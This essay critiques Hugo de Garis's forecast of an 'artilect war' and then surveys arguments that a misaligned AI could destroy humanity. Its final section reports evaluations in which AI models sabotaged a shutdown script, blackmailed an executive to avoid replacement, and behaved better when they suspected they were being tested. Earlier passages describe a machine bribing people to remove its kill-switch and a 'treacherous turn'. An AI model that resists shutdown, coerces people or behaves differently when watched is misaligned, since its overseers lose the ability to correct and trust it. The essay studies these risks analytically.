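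De Garis based his figure of one bit per atom on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two. He expected the doublings to reach single atoms by about 2020. In 2017, IBM researchers stored a bit on a single holmium atom, but they needed a special microscope and a temperature near absolute zero. No memory chip on sale comes close to that density. A delay of some decades would matter little to a forecast about the late 21st century, but heat is a harder problem.

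An AND gate, one of the basic switches in a computer, takes in two bits and puts out one. If the output is 0, nobody can work out which of three possible inputs produced it. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that losing a bit in this way must release some heat, at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. If every switch in the handheld device lost a bit, it would give off

10⁴⁰ × 3 × 10⁻²¹ = 3 × 10¹⁹ watts,

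which is more than a hundred times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. De Garis knows that such a device would explode. He relies on *reversible computing*, which uses gates with as many outputs as inputs, so that no information disappears. The computer works out an answer, copies it, and then runs backwards to where it started. In theory this produces almost no heat. But the known designs for reversible circuits save energy by switching slowly, and de Garis wants his atoms to switch in a femtosecond.

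Even if somebody solved this, 10⁴⁰ bits per second would measure activity rather than intelligence, which depends on how the switching is organised. The atoms in a cup of tea also change state at a very high rate. A single high-end AI chip of the mid-2020s does about 10¹⁵ calculations a second on 16-bit numbers, which already exceeds de Garis's figure for the brain, but nobody considers the chip alone a mind.

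De Garis concedes that computing power alone doesn't produce intelligence. He writes in 2008 that the best supercomputers are close to the brain's bit rate but "far from being intelligent by human standards". He thinks researchers still need to know how the brain uses its circuits, which neuroscience will have to supply. In the 2001 draft, he reports that some colleagues had accused him of treating memory and speed as sufficient. He also allows that the physicist Roger Penrose may be right that a conscious machine would need more than computation. He replies that nature assembles molecules into intelligent, conscious babies, so science can eventually learn to do it too. This is a good reason to think such a machine is possible, but it doesn't help predict when one will be built.

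De Garis's own calculations also disagree about how far above humans an artilect would be. In the draft he works out how many brains would fit into an asteroid of 10⁴⁰ atoms. He allows a trillion bits for simulating each neuron and counts 10¹⁰ neurons to a brain:

10⁴⁰ ÷ (10¹² × 10¹⁰) = 10¹⁸ brains.

De Garis adds that these minds would think a million times faster than people. Multiplying their number by that speed gives 10²⁴, a trillionth of the 10³⁶ he gives for an asteroid in 2008. The result depends on whether he counts brains or bits. In either case, a huge number of human-level minds is different from one far cleverer mind, just as having a hundred times as many physicists doesn't give a country one who is a hundred times as clever as Einstein.

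De Garis relies on a future "intelligence theory" to explain how to build a mind smarter than a human's. Scientists would plot people's IQ against features of their brains, such as the number of connections per neuron, and extend the trend beyond the human range. Nobody knows whether such a trend exists, or how far it would continue.

Size would also limit how quickly the machine's parts could communicate. An asteroid of 10⁴⁰ atoms is about seven kilometres across, so light takes more than 20 millionths of a second to cross it. In that time, each atom could switch 20 billion times. In a human brain, a signal can cross from one side to the other before most neurons have fired again. An asteroid running at full speed might therefore behave more like many separate minds than a single one.

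De Garis calculates that an artilect with only human-level intelligence could finish a four-year doctorate in 30 seconds. Four years of 50 five-day weeks, at eight hours a day, come to 28.8 million seconds, which he divides by a million. This might work in pure mathematics, but a biologist would still have to wait for experiments on mice to finish.

De Garis then says all his numbers are too small, because a quantum computer with N quantum bits can in a sense do 2ᴺ calculations at once. This overstates what such a machine can do, because reading out the result gives only N ordinary bits, and known quantum algorithms have a huge advantage over ordinary computers only on particular problems, such as factoring large numbers. He admits that the best quantum computers of 2001 had about seven quantum bits.

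The forecast could still be right even if most of these objections are correct. A machine doesn't have to be trillions of times cleverer than people to frighten them, and ten times might be enough. But the large figures can't be used to predict when such a machine will arrive, because that depends on knowledge researchers don't yet have.

### A line through three wars

De Garis's graph of war deaths in the 2008 paper runs from 1800 to 2100 and has four entries. It lists 1 million deaths for the Napoleonic wars, 20 million for the First World War and 50 to 100 million for the Second. The fourth entry, "Billions" for the artilect war, is the forecast itself, so the trend consists of three wars.

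He doesn't print the calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct. The middle of his range for the Second World War is 75 million. An increase from 1 million in 1815 to 75 million in 1945 is 6.2 doublings in 130 years, or one about every 21 years. At that rate there is time for almost seven more doublings by 2090:

75 million × 2^(145 ÷ 20.9) ≈ 9 billion.

This would be nearly everyone on Earth. De Garis acknowledges in the draft that humanity would almost wipe itself out to avoid being wiped out.

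The result depends heavily on the choice of wars. Common modern estimates for the Napoleonic wars begin at about 3.5 million deaths, and using that figure as the starting point cuts the forecast toll in 2090 to about 2.3 billion. De Garis leaves out the Taiping Rebellion, a Chinese civil war that ended in 1864 and killed at least 20 million people, the same number he gives for the First World War half a century later.

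| Line drawn through | Deaths double every | Deaths in a major war in 2090 |
|---|---|---|
| Napoleonic wars (1 million) and Second World War | 21 years | 9 billion |
| Napoleonic wars (3.5 million) and Second World War | 29 years | 2.3 billion |
| Taiping Rebellion (20 million) and Second World War | 42 years | 0.8 billion |
| First World War (20 million) and Second World War | 14 years | 90 billion |

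The figure in the last row is about nine times the number of people likely to be alive. The method gives anything from 0.8 to 90 billion depending on which wars are included, so it is no basis for a forecast.

Researchers who study all wars, instead of the few largest, find no such upward trend. In 2018 the computer scientist Aaron Clauset published *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, an analysis of 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Most were small, a few were enormous, and their sizes roughly followed a *power law*, in which the number of events falls by a constant factor each time the size goes up tenfold. For wars this factor is only about 3.4, so enormous wars are rare but not anomalous. Clauset found that both the violence of 1914 to 1945 and the relative quiet afterwards could be chance fluctuations in an unchanging process. The quiet would have to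 last another 100 to 140 years before it counted as a real trend.

A power law also explains how de Garis could see a trend where there may be none. He plotted record-breaking wars, and each record must exceed the last. War sizes are so uneven that the typical record almost quadruples whenever the number of wars doubles, even if war becomes no more dangerous.

In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller likewise found no general trend, up or down, in how deadly wars become once they have started. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2016), the statisticians Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb studied two thousand years of conflict, adjusting past deaths for world population growth and accounting for the fact that no war can kill more people than exist. They found no trend in the time between the largest conflicts. They also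 warned that the historical average understates the danger, because the worst possible war would be far deadlier than any on record.

They were all arguing mainly against optimists who believe war is dying out. But their results are just as much a problem for de Garis's forecast, which depends on wars growing larger.

Clauset's model doesn't rule out gigadeath. In the model, a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War, about 17 million, occurs on average once in roughly 160 years. A war with a billion battle deaths would be 60 times as large and about nine times as rare, occurring once in some 1,400 years, which is about a 7% chance per century. If civilians died in the same proportion as in the Second World War, a war with a billion total deaths would involve fewer battle deaths and occur more often, perhaps once in six or seven centuries. These estimates extrapolate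 far beyond the model's data, and the model doesn't account for new weapons. Still, a chance of this order is frightening, though it is far below the near-certainty that de Garis claims.

De Garis reaches near-certainty partly by confusing the size of a war with its probability. He calls billions of deaths the "characteristic number" for any major war late in the century. Even if that figure were correct, it would describe how deadly such a war would be, not how likely. By the line on his graph, a major war in 2026 would kill about 1.1 billion people, yet no war since 1945 has killed more than a few million. De Garis could answer that none of these was a major war in his sense, but then the forecast depends on how often major wars happen, which his graph doesn't show. The figure also isn't specific to artilects, since it would apply equally to a war over territory or religion.

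Future weapons are a much better argument for the size of the war. If late-century armies have artificial plagues, or machines that eat all the plants, billions of people could die, regardless of how many died in the Napoleonic Wars.

### Asking the audience

De Garis used to end his talks with a vote. In the 2008 wording, he asked people whether they "feel personally that humanity should build artilects", which he described as godlike, despite the risk that they might decide to wipe out humanity. He had expected about 10% to vote yes (Cosmists) and 90% no (Terrans). The first audience split about 50/50, and later ones ranged from 60/40 to 40/60.

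De Garis first thought the votes at his talks split almost evenly because the ideas were so new that people were voting almost at random. To test this, he described the horrors of gigadeath more vividly and gave the Terran arguments more weight, but the votes stayed near the middle. He then attributed the split to the mixed feelings people described to him after his talks, and he expected such an even division to make the war more bitter.

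De Garis's first explanation is still possible. If 100 people each toss a coin, the number of heads will fall between 40 and 60 about 95% of the time, which is the range he reports. He doesn't say how many audiences he asked or how many people were in each, so readers can't tell whether the differences between audiences are more than chance.

People who attend a lecture on godlike machines are not a representative sample of humanity. De Garis himself guesses in the draft that intelligent, curious and well-educated people will lean towards Cosmism. If so, university audiences contain too many Cosmists, and the rest of the public must be more Terran than the votes at his lectures suggest. Only representative surveys can show how the public divides.

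Answers to the question are also poor evidence of who would fight. Respondents can't choose a delay, a limit on machine intelligence or a safer way of building artilects, and the question doesn't quantify the risk or mention a war. Saying yes after an exciting talk means accepting a hypothetical risk, which is very different from being ready to kill or die for the project.

The votes also fit badly with his belief that fear will eventually turn most people into Terrans, since they barely changed when he added fear to the talk. He could reasonably reply that a lecture is much less frightening than a household robot that has become as clever as its owner. But then the votes are little guide to how people will feel once such robots exist, and he can't use them as evidence that the camps will be evenly matched.

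### How long the climb takes

De Garis writes in the draft that, of all the questions readers sent him, one about timing made him think the most. The correspondent pointed out that exponentially improving electronic brains would show whether they were hostile before people had finished arguing, let alone gone to war. De Garis agreed that if machines reached human intelligence within about ten years, there would be no time for the conflict, and that this would destroy "the whole point of this book".

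De Garis answered the objection by assuming that the climbing time would be long. In his reply he expected it to take decades, though elsewhere in the draft he expected at least ten years and put the shortest climb that could lead to a war at about five. He thought the public and governments would need only 5 to 10 years to start acting once household machines showed real intelligence. He also doubted that the first real achievements in brain building would come within 50 years. He had been less cautious in 1989, when he expected brain-like computers within one or two generations.

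De Garis expects machine intelligence to rise slowly because he thinks engineers will have to copy the brain. The brain evolved as a jumble of new parts added to older ones, so he expects neuroscientists to decipher it one piece at a time. Each piece would make the machines a little smarter, and the public would have time to see the progress and worry about it.

The need to understand the brain was supposed to give humanity decades, but it did not delay the language models of the 2020s. These models are artificial neural networks loosely inspired by the brain, and their developers built them without waiting for anyone to decipher it. They trained the networks on enormous amounts of text, automatically adjusting the connections until the predictions improved.

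De Garis's assumption of a long, slow rise in machine intelligence also conflicts with his hardware forecast. He expects computers to have far more raw power than the brain long before anyone knows how to make them intelligent. Once somebody found the missing principles, the machines to exploit them would already exist, and progress could be very sudden. A slow rise becomes less plausible the further hardware gets ahead. He would answer that the principles will be found piece by piece, but with so much spare computing power, even one important piece could make a big difference.

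Climbing time has no direct measure, but one of the best available substitutes is the *time horizon* used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates how long skilled people need for each task in a set, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR estimated a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, and every 89 days since 2024.

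De Garis explains exponential growth with a list of numbers that starts at 0.1 and keeps doubling. The numbers stay low for a long time, and he labels them "exploding" after about 20 doublings. The list is only a teaching aid and its units mean nothing, but it shows that whether there is enough time for his war depends on the pace of doubling. Twenty doublings take almost 11 years at 196 days each, which is long enough, but a little under five years at 89 days each, which is too short by his own rule.

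METR's figures have serious limits. The tasks are mostly software work with clear goals and easily scored results, so they leave out much of what people do in a job. A model that succeeds half the time may also be too unreliable to work alone. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May it put the horizon of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because the test had too few long tasks. Extending METR's trend into the future would also repeat the mistake de Garis made with the wars, although METR has many more data points.

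It is unclear whether or when the climb began. De Garis did not expect it before 2030, but the conversation machines he describes as the first stage of public unease arrived in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. If the climb started then, his five-year limit runs out in late 2027 and his ten years in late 2032. If explosive growth comes before late 2027, then under his theory the artilect war never happens and people face machines they may be unable to control. If the climb continues into the 2030s, the two camps would have the time he thinks they need, though decades earlier than he expected and without the late-century weapons on which his death toll depends.

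## How researchers, transhumanists and scholars answered de Garis

The people who answered de Garis between 1997 and 2012 argued about whether humans would fight over machines. Some doubted that he was serious, and few checked his figures. He replied to many of them, mostly in a chapter of readers' letters in the 2001 draft.

### The Extropians mailing list

Some of the earliest reactions came from people who should have been Cosmists or Cyborgs in de Garis's scheme. The Extropians were *transhumanists*, people who want to extend human abilities and lifespans through technology. Goertzel's *The Extropian Creed* (2000) describes them as a California-centred group that wanted to advance every technology as fast as possible and get rid of governments in the process.

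In August 1997, Hal Finney wrote to their mailing list about an interview with de Garis in *Wired*. He noticed the likeness to Moravec, but also that de Garis expected more violence. The Terrans would chase the Cosmists into space, and the Cosmists would have to arm themselves as quickly as possible. Finney did not say which version he found more likely. He added that de Garis was still trying to build a brain of a million neurons, and concluded that he had "a ways to go before his machines take over". The message seems to have drawn no replies.

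At least one other member found the labels useful. In September 1997, *Re: Rifkin speaks in SCI AM* compared them with virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier's division between people who want to evolve and "Stewards" who want to preserve what exists. The message put Jeremy Rifkin, a campaigner against genetic engineering, entirely on the Terran side. But Rifkin was worried about genes, and by then people had quarrelled for years over whether to alter human nature, often bitterly, without going to war.

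Two years later, in *Artilects & stuff*, den Otter (1999) quoted the forecast of a war with billions of deaths and wrote that he "couldn't agree more". He supposed he must be a Terran, "though it sounds a bit Luddite". Another member, Spike Jones, asked which team he should join if he thought artilects were extremely dangerous but could not be stopped forever, so responsible people would have to develop them carefully. De Garis has no name for such a person, since his Cosmists accept the risk of extermination that Jones wanted to reduce.

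Yudkowsky (1999) answered, "Probably the Grown-Ups Team," in *Re: Artilects & stuff*. Eliezer Yudkowsky had just turned 20 and later became one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI. He added that de Garis seemed to expect the camps to settle their differences in "some sort of planetary debating match" instead of by war. Yudkowsky was plainly mistaken, since the quotation that opened the thread was about a war.

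The discussion then turned from the war to controlling AI. Den Otter doubted that Asimov's laws would control an AI and said he would rather join an "uploading team", which would copy human minds into computers. Yudkowsky replied later the same day that if a method could preserve den Otter's motives as he became a superhuman mind, it could also be used to make a reliably benevolent machine. This was a good reply because it showed that uploading does not avoid the problem of controlling a growing mind's goals, which de Garis had worried about in 1989.

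In June 2000 list members heard about a Discovery Channel documentary on the "gigadeath artilect war". One joked that Bill Joy was to blame. Joy, a computer scientist, had recently argued in *Wired* that humanity should give up some dangerous technologies. Yudkowsky (2000) pointed out that de Garis had started long before Joy, but wrote that both men gave the impression "it's all just a game to them". He thought they enjoyed looking concerned on television and chose their remedies for dramatic effect.

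The accusation of insincerity is hard to reconcile with the draft, where de Garis describes his nightmares and worries about being remembered for mass death. He was a practised publicist, but people can seek publicity for things they believe. The complaint about remedies is fairer, because "Cosmists versus Terrans" describes a quarrel but not how to end it, and de Garis recommended little apart from public debate.

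### What his readers asked

In the draft, one reader argues for what de Garis calls a "sweetness and light" future, in which people and machines live in harmony. The reader writes that humans have evolved past apes and feel no inclination to exterminate them. De Garis finds this naive because it relies on trusting the machines. He points the reader to how people treat cows and pigs, and warns that an artilect of human intelligence would be a genius an hour later.

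The example of the apes supports de Garis's case. All the other great apes are now endangered, mainly because people hunted them and cleared their forests, which did not require anyone to want them extinct. But his reply covers only what the machines might do, and the reader also denied that people would go to war over them. On that point, de Garis says that Terran leaders will not tolerate the risk and that his critic "would never be a general or a political leader", but real generals and political leaders have tolerated the risk of nuclear war for decades.

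Another reader suggests building a bomb into every artilect so that humans remain the masters. De Garis admits that this might work for a single, unconnected machine. But if the intelligence is spread over a network, people would have to destroy the whole network. He compares this to wrecking the internet and all the world's computers, which would put millions of people out of work and leave many of them to starve. A clever machine would also know about the bomb, and might offer someone money or a cure for cancer to remove it.

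This is one of his best answers. He says it relies on the machine having a survival instinct, but he does not need an assumption that strong. A machine with almost any goal has a reason to stay switched on, because it cannot pursue the goal once it is off. The network example also works without a hostile machine, since people may hesitate to switch off something they depend on.

De Garis uses a similar argument against a programmer who says that machines can't fire missiles unless someone gives them the ability. He replies that an artilect could bargain for that ability with valuable discoveries, such as a way to run the world economy without major slumps. An artilect with very little contact with the world would be safer, but he asks why anyone would then build it. His question still holds up, because safety and usefulness can conflict in ordinary engineering, even when the machine is much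 less clever than an artilect. His picture of a "super Sherlock Holmes" that deduces how the world works from a few clues is more speculative, because clever reasoning can't always replace missing information.

His answer about Asimov's laws is more mixed. A reader proposes putting "respect for humanity" into the basic software of the first artilects, so that later generations inherit it. De Garis replies that engineers can't write rules into a brain they have evolved and do not understand. This is a serious difficulty, which also applies to neural networks trained by other means. He adds that a sufficiently smart artilect could undo its programming if it chose to. But, like the self-modifying artilect of his 1989 essay, a machine that respected humanity would have a reason to keep that respect.

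He is also unfair to Asimov, whose laws he says he rejected as naive in his teens. According to a post on the website of The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, Asimov himself seemed to be exploring in his stories whether the laws were adequate. Many of the plots depend on a law producing unexpected behaviour.

De Garis never properly answers a reader who asks why engineers shouldn't stop just short of the artilect and build only machines without self-awareness. The reader suggests testing each machine with a mirror and destroying any that recognises itself. De Garis objects that many Cosmists would consider this murder, and lists the attractions of Cosmism. His reply explains why some people would break the limit, but not why a limit would fail or why humanity shouldn't try one. The mirror test is also only a detail of the proposal, and the reader could have given it up.

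The letter that upset de Garis most was a cutting from the *Crypt Newsletter*, which called him a "technoquack". It mocked him for warning the public about machines he was himself trying to build, and reported that he was looking for a Hollywood agent. Goertzel pointed out the same contradiction more kindly in his profile of de Garis. He wrote that Joy and Lanier criticised technologies only indirectly connected with their own work, while de Garis worked directly on brains and was "a seething, bubbling mass of contradictions".

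De Garis answers that specialists see the danger decades before the public and have a duty to speak. Too many of the physicists who built nuclear weapons, he writes, had qualms only after the bombs were dropped. He also says that the research would continue without him. The first answer is good, because someone can build a thing and still want others to have a say in whether to finish it. The second is an excuse that every researcher in a dangerous field could use, including those whose resignations might have made a difference. He doesn't answer the remark about Hollywood. The charge of hypocrisy concerns his character more than his forecast of war, which could be accurate even if he is a hypocrite.

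One friendlier correspondent, a former reporter, advised him not to let journalists bait him into outrageous quotes, because a frightened public might shut down his research. De Garis promised to watch public opinion and to tone down his warnings if necessary, but qualified the promise with "perhaps".

### A horror story or an apocalypse

An older version of Wikipedia's article on de Garis quotes two other researchers on the scenario. Chris Malcolm, a roboticist at the University of Edinburgh, dismissed it as "entertaining science fiction horror stories" that had happened to catch the media's attention. Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, called it a "hellish nightmare" of the kind shown in films such as *The Terminator*. A Stanford student project from the mid-2000s described the predictions as "quite unnerving" but added that most people left such scenarios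 to Hollywood.

None of these remarks gives a reason to think the forecast is false. Science fiction writers also described space travel and atomic bombs before engineers built them. Warwick was describing how terrible the future would be, not how likely. He was also an odd ally for the sceptics, since he had predicted in *March of the Machines* (1997) that machines would come to dominate humans. He later had electronics implanted in his arm as an experiment in becoming a cyborg.

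Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies, took the book more seriously as a piece of writing. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), he compares the work of de Garis, Moravec, Kurzweil and others with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. The ancient writers felt alienated from a corrupt world and expected God to replace it soon with a perfect one, where the saved would live in purified bodies. Geraci finds the same pattern in predictions that intelligent machines will soon transform the world and free minds from their biological limits. He reads de Garis's war as the violent upheaval before the new world.

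Much in de Garis's own writing supports this reading. He begins the draft by saying that the prospect of building godlike creatures fills him with "religious awe", and later calls the artilect "a religion for me". When a reader asks what could justify the risk, he first mentions the "religious pull to create godlike creatures". He also speculates that vast numbers of species throughout the universe may have faced a "Cosmist transition" from biological to artificial minds, which perhaps only a few survived. The resemblance extends to the plot, in which a few people see what is coming and try to warn the rest before humanity divides into two camps for a decisive war.

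But the comparison fits Kurzweil better, since he promises immortality. Ancient apocalypses consoled believers by assuring them that they would be saved and their enemies punished. De Garis's believers may create a god that kills them, and he lies awake imagining the deaths of his own descendants.

Even if the forecast fit the religious pattern perfectly, it could still be right. People also used the language of Armageddon to describe nuclear war, which was a threat from real missiles. The pattern is more useful for finding weak evidence, because an author who finds a story compelling may not notice which parts he has assumed. De Garis assumes two evenly matched camps and one enormous war, and he supports these assumptions with a show of hands and a graph of three wars.

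Geraci's reading also supports de Garis's forecast in one respect. De Garis predicts that people will become devoted to building artilects with religious intensity, and he is himself an example, though his case doesn't show whether millions of others will follow him.

### Kurzweil and the merger

De Garis debated the forecast with Kurzweil in *Human V2.0*, a 2006 programme in the BBC's science series *Horizon*. Kurzweil expects humans to merge with their machines. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicts that microscopic devices in the brain will connect people to computers, and that the artificial part of their thinking will eventually far exceed the biological part. He would still consider these people human. He had already predicted that people would store their minds as files and back them up often. *There Were Cyborgs on the Earth in Those Days*, an article in the church magazine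 *Good News*, quotes his prediction that people would feel "nostalgia for our humble carbon-based roots", much as they did for vinyl records.

If Kurzweil is right, there would be no separate sides to fight the war. De Garis had already heard this idea at a talk in Melbourne, from an audience member who thought that people and artilects would gradually merge. He answered that he saw only "distrust, hatred, and in the longer term, war". He had at first left the Cyborgs out of his scheme, and he explains in the draft that he wanted to keep the scenario simple.

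In *Human Limits?*, de Garis (2012) sums up his reply to Kurzweil's side by saying that transhumanists want to augment humanity, but the technology will "drown" it. He repeats his argument about the grain of circuitry in a baby's brain, this time using a cubic millimetre of sand that could process a quintillion times as much information as a brain.

Kurzweil and de Garis agree that the biological part of a Cyborg will become tiny, but they disagree about whether this matters. De Garis assumes that the real person is whatever does most of the processing. However, a founder can direct a company whose employees do nearly all the work. Similarly, if a Cyborg's enormous new capacities served the old brain's memories and attachments, it would be reasonable to say that the person had survived, though it's less clear that the old brain would stay in charge.

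Whether there is a war depends on whether people who remain unaltered will tolerate those who alter themselves. De Garis has a point here, because Kurzweil's picture works smoothly only if nearly everyone joins in. However, rich and poor countries have adopted almost every major technology at different times, usually without fighting over it. Brain implants may be more alarming than telephones, but de Garis has to show that they would be alarming enough to start a war, and he can't do that with his argument about processing rates.

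### Goertzel's cosmism

Goertzel was de Garis's most sympathetic critic and a colleague. They guest-edited a journal issue on artificial brains together, as Danaylov mentions, and Goertzel was an editor of the conference volume that contained de Garis's 2008 paper. Goertzel interviewed him for *H+ Magazine*, a transhumanist publication, and later published their conversations in a book alongside other interviews from 2010 to 2012. 33rd Square's *Between Ape and Artilect* (2014) describes the collection, whose title borrows de Garis's word "artilect".

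Goertzel had stated his main disagreement years earlier, in his profile written while de Garis was in Brussels. He finds the political predictions much less convincing than the scientific work. He doubts there will be another world war, and suspects that if there is one, people will fight it over "old fashioned concerns like religion and money and national pride". He still calls the dilemma "real and inescapable", and expects the quarrel between AI's boosters and detractors to become a huge part of public debate, mixed up with the usual human conflicts.

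This is the best objection made to the forecast in that period. A quarrel over AI would start in a world that already has armies, borders and political parties, and people rarely drop their other loyalties when a new issue appears. De Garis himself relies on the persistence of national loyalties when he expects the rivalry between the United States and China to drive the research. A Chinese Cosmist and an American one might want the same machine, but neither would want the other's government to have it first. De Garis could answer that a threat to the whole species would override such loyalties, but he would need evidence for that.

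The two men also mean different things by "cosmism". In *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010), Goertzel describes it as a practical philosophy of exploring, understanding and enjoying the universe, with joy, growth and choice as its central values. He expects people to merge with technology and spread to the stars, but he also values choice, so people could decline. De Garis's Cosmists are willing to let humanity die so that artilects can exist. Goertzel's three values don't require this, and his cosmism lies somewhere between the positions of de Garis's Cosmists and Cyborgs.

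The difference matters because the word "cosmism" is now also used in another debate. In 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), they argue that these movements overlap, descend from twentieth-century eugenics, and use promises of utopia and threats of extinction to justify building dangerous AI. The C refers to modern cosmism, whose main exponent is Goertzel. Its inclusion does not imply that everyone in the bundle accepts the extermination of humanity. Critics have objected that the acronym lumps together people with incompatible views. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said he had never met a cosmist.

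Gebru and Torres disagree with de Garis about who the opponents are. They place people who want to speed up AI and people who fear that it will kill everyone in the same family, because both treat superintelligence as the most important thing in the world. De Garis expects the two groups to kill each other. An amiable discussion of the war on the Extropians' mailing list, between a self-described Terran and several enthusiasts, gives some support to Gebru and Torres. But de Garis expects most Terrans to come from the general public, which the list did not represent.

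### The falling-out of 2012

In August 2012, de Garis attacked the transhumanists in an essay for *H+ Magazine*. His main target was the Singularity Institute, a research organisation that Yudkowsky had co-founded in 2000 to speed up the development of self-improving AI. Yudkowsky later grew worried about the risks, and the Institute's central purpose became working out how such an AI could remain friendly to humans as it modified itself. 33rd Square's *Hugo De Garis Falls Out With The Transhumanists* (2012) sets out his five arguments.

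De Garis first calls the goal "intellectually contemptible", arguing that humans can't anticipate the motives of a mind trillions of trillions of times above their own. This confuses predicting a machine's actions with predicting its goals. A programmer can't predict the moves of a chess program that plays better than she does, but she can predict that it will try to win. The Institute hoped to choose the machine's goals, though nobody had shown how.

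In two of the other arguments, de Garis repeats his old point that brain-like, evolved machines are too complex to predict. He adds that cosmic rays could damage molecular circuits and change a friendly machine's behaviour. Engineers already protect satellites against radiation by storing extra copies of data and correcting errors automatically, so radiation is a much smaller problem than the others.

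His remaining argument is that funding the Institute is pointless because Terran politicians will outlaw artilects whatever it says. 33rd Square considers this by far the weakest of the five, because somebody will build the machines anyway if they can. De Garis should have seen the problem, since his own forecast assumes that a ban will fail. If a ban succeeded, there would be no artilects, but if it failed, people would badly need a way to make them friendly. 33rd Square agrees with him that this may be impossible, but considers it foolish to build artilects without even trying.

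Goertzel had also criticised the Institute, but he thought it exaggerated the danger, whereas de Garis thought it exaggerated the chance of preventing it. Goertzel's *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)* (2010) reconstructs the Institute's argument that an advanced general AI built without a proof that it is friendly will probably improve itself very fast. It will then probably become a superhuman mind whose values are too unlike human ones for it to keep people happy, or keep them around at all. Goertzel accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but rejects the premises.

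Early writers on AI safety seem to have taken little from de Garis. There is little record of their response to him, and the clearest examples are messages in which Yudkowsky treats him as a showman. His low standing among researchers was probably one reason, but he also gave safety writers nothing to work on, because they were looking for a way to keep a superintelligence friendly and he told them that none could exist.

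## Misalignment as a rival account of the danger

The safety writers whom de Garis attacked in 2012 had their own account of how a superintelligence could destroy humanity. They held that a capable enough machine whose goals differed from what its makers intended could kill everyone, even if it hated no one and people never took sides or went to war with each other.

### Why almost any goal would do

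Yudkowsky set out an early version of the misalignment account in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), written for the Singularity Institute. He argued that people expect machines to rebel because they imagine themselves in the machine's place. Humans resent their masters because evolution gave them the capacity to do so, whereas a machine has only the motives its construction gives it. By the same reasoning, nobody can count on a machine to be kind. In a 2008 book chapter, Yudkowsky argued that an AI could destroy people without hating them, because they are made of atoms it could use for something else.

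The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro explained why such a machine would get in people's way even if its programmer gave it no ambition or fear of death. His example in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) is a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. It can't win while it is off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. More computing power would help it analyse positions, so it has a reason to take over other machines. It also has a reason to resist any change to its goal, because a robot with a different goal would win fewer games.

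Unlike the self-modifying artilect of the 1989 essay, the chess robot protects its values from change, even if its makers got them slightly wrong.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its standard form in a 2012 paper and then in *Superintelligence* (2014). His *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very clever machine need not be wise or kind. His *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that a few intermediate aims, such as surviving and gaining resources, serve almost every final goal. He imagines an AI whose goal is to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture in mathematics, and which turns the solar system, including the bodies of the people who wanted the answer, into computers to work on the problem. Bostrom also described a "treacherous turn", in which a machine with bad goals behaves well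 for strategic reasons while it is weak, then acts on those goals once it is too strong for anyone to stop.

A simple count shows where "almost any" comes from. Suppose a machine can end up in one of four states. In one of them it is off, and it can reach the other three only by staying on. Give each state a random value between 0 and 1, and let the machine head for the best one. The chance that "off" is the best is 1 in 4, so the machine prefers to stay on with a probability of 3/4. If staying on leads to n different states, the probability is

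n ÷ (n + 1),

which is 99.9% for a thousand states. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). But the results concern machines that choose perfectly and goals that somebody draws at random. Engineers don't draw goals at random. They train a system on a huge number of examples of what they want, and the argument needs a further reason to think the training will miss.

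Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, then president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), offer a rival account of the danger in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They write that developers grow a modern AI instead of designing it, adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, and that nobody can then tell from the numbers what its goals are. They compare this with evolution, which selected human ancestors for passing on their genes and produced, among other things, a taste for sugar. Once humans were clever enough, they invented sweeteners with no calories. Similarly, an AI that learned to please its users might, once it had more options, prefer something other than happy human beings. They conclude that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die.

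The comparison explains how a system can end up wanting something other than what it was trained to pursue, but it is less helpful for predicting how large the difference will be. Developers inspect and correct their systems every day, which evolution never did, and most people still want children despite the invention of sweeteners. The near-certainty in the book's title therefore also depends on the claims that corrections that work on a weak machine will fail on one strong enough to resist them, and that humanity will get only one attempt.

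### Agents that went beyond their instructions

For most of this period the case consisted of arguments and imaginary machines, but by 2025 researchers could test real ones. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, gave models some mathematics problems and warned them that a script would shut them down before they had finished. OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even when told to allow the shutdown. This resembles the behavior of Omohundro's chess robot, but the models may have been trying to follow two conflicting orders. When researchers at Google DeepMind reran the test with instructions that clearly put the shutdown ahead of the problems, the resistance disappeared.

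Anthropic published a more disturbing test, *Agentic Misalignment*, in June 2025. It gave 16 models from several developers access to the emails of a fictional company. In one scene, a model learned that an executive was having an affair and was about to replace it. Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's own model, threatened to expose him in 96% of runs, though Anthropic had written the scene so that the model had few other ways to save itself. De Garis had imagined a network of machines blackmailing its programmers in his 2001 draft. In a variant where the model first considered whether the scene was real, it used blackmail in 55% of the runs where it decided the scene was real and about 7% of the runs where it suspected a test. Developers who rely on tests may therefore see better behaviour than the public will get.

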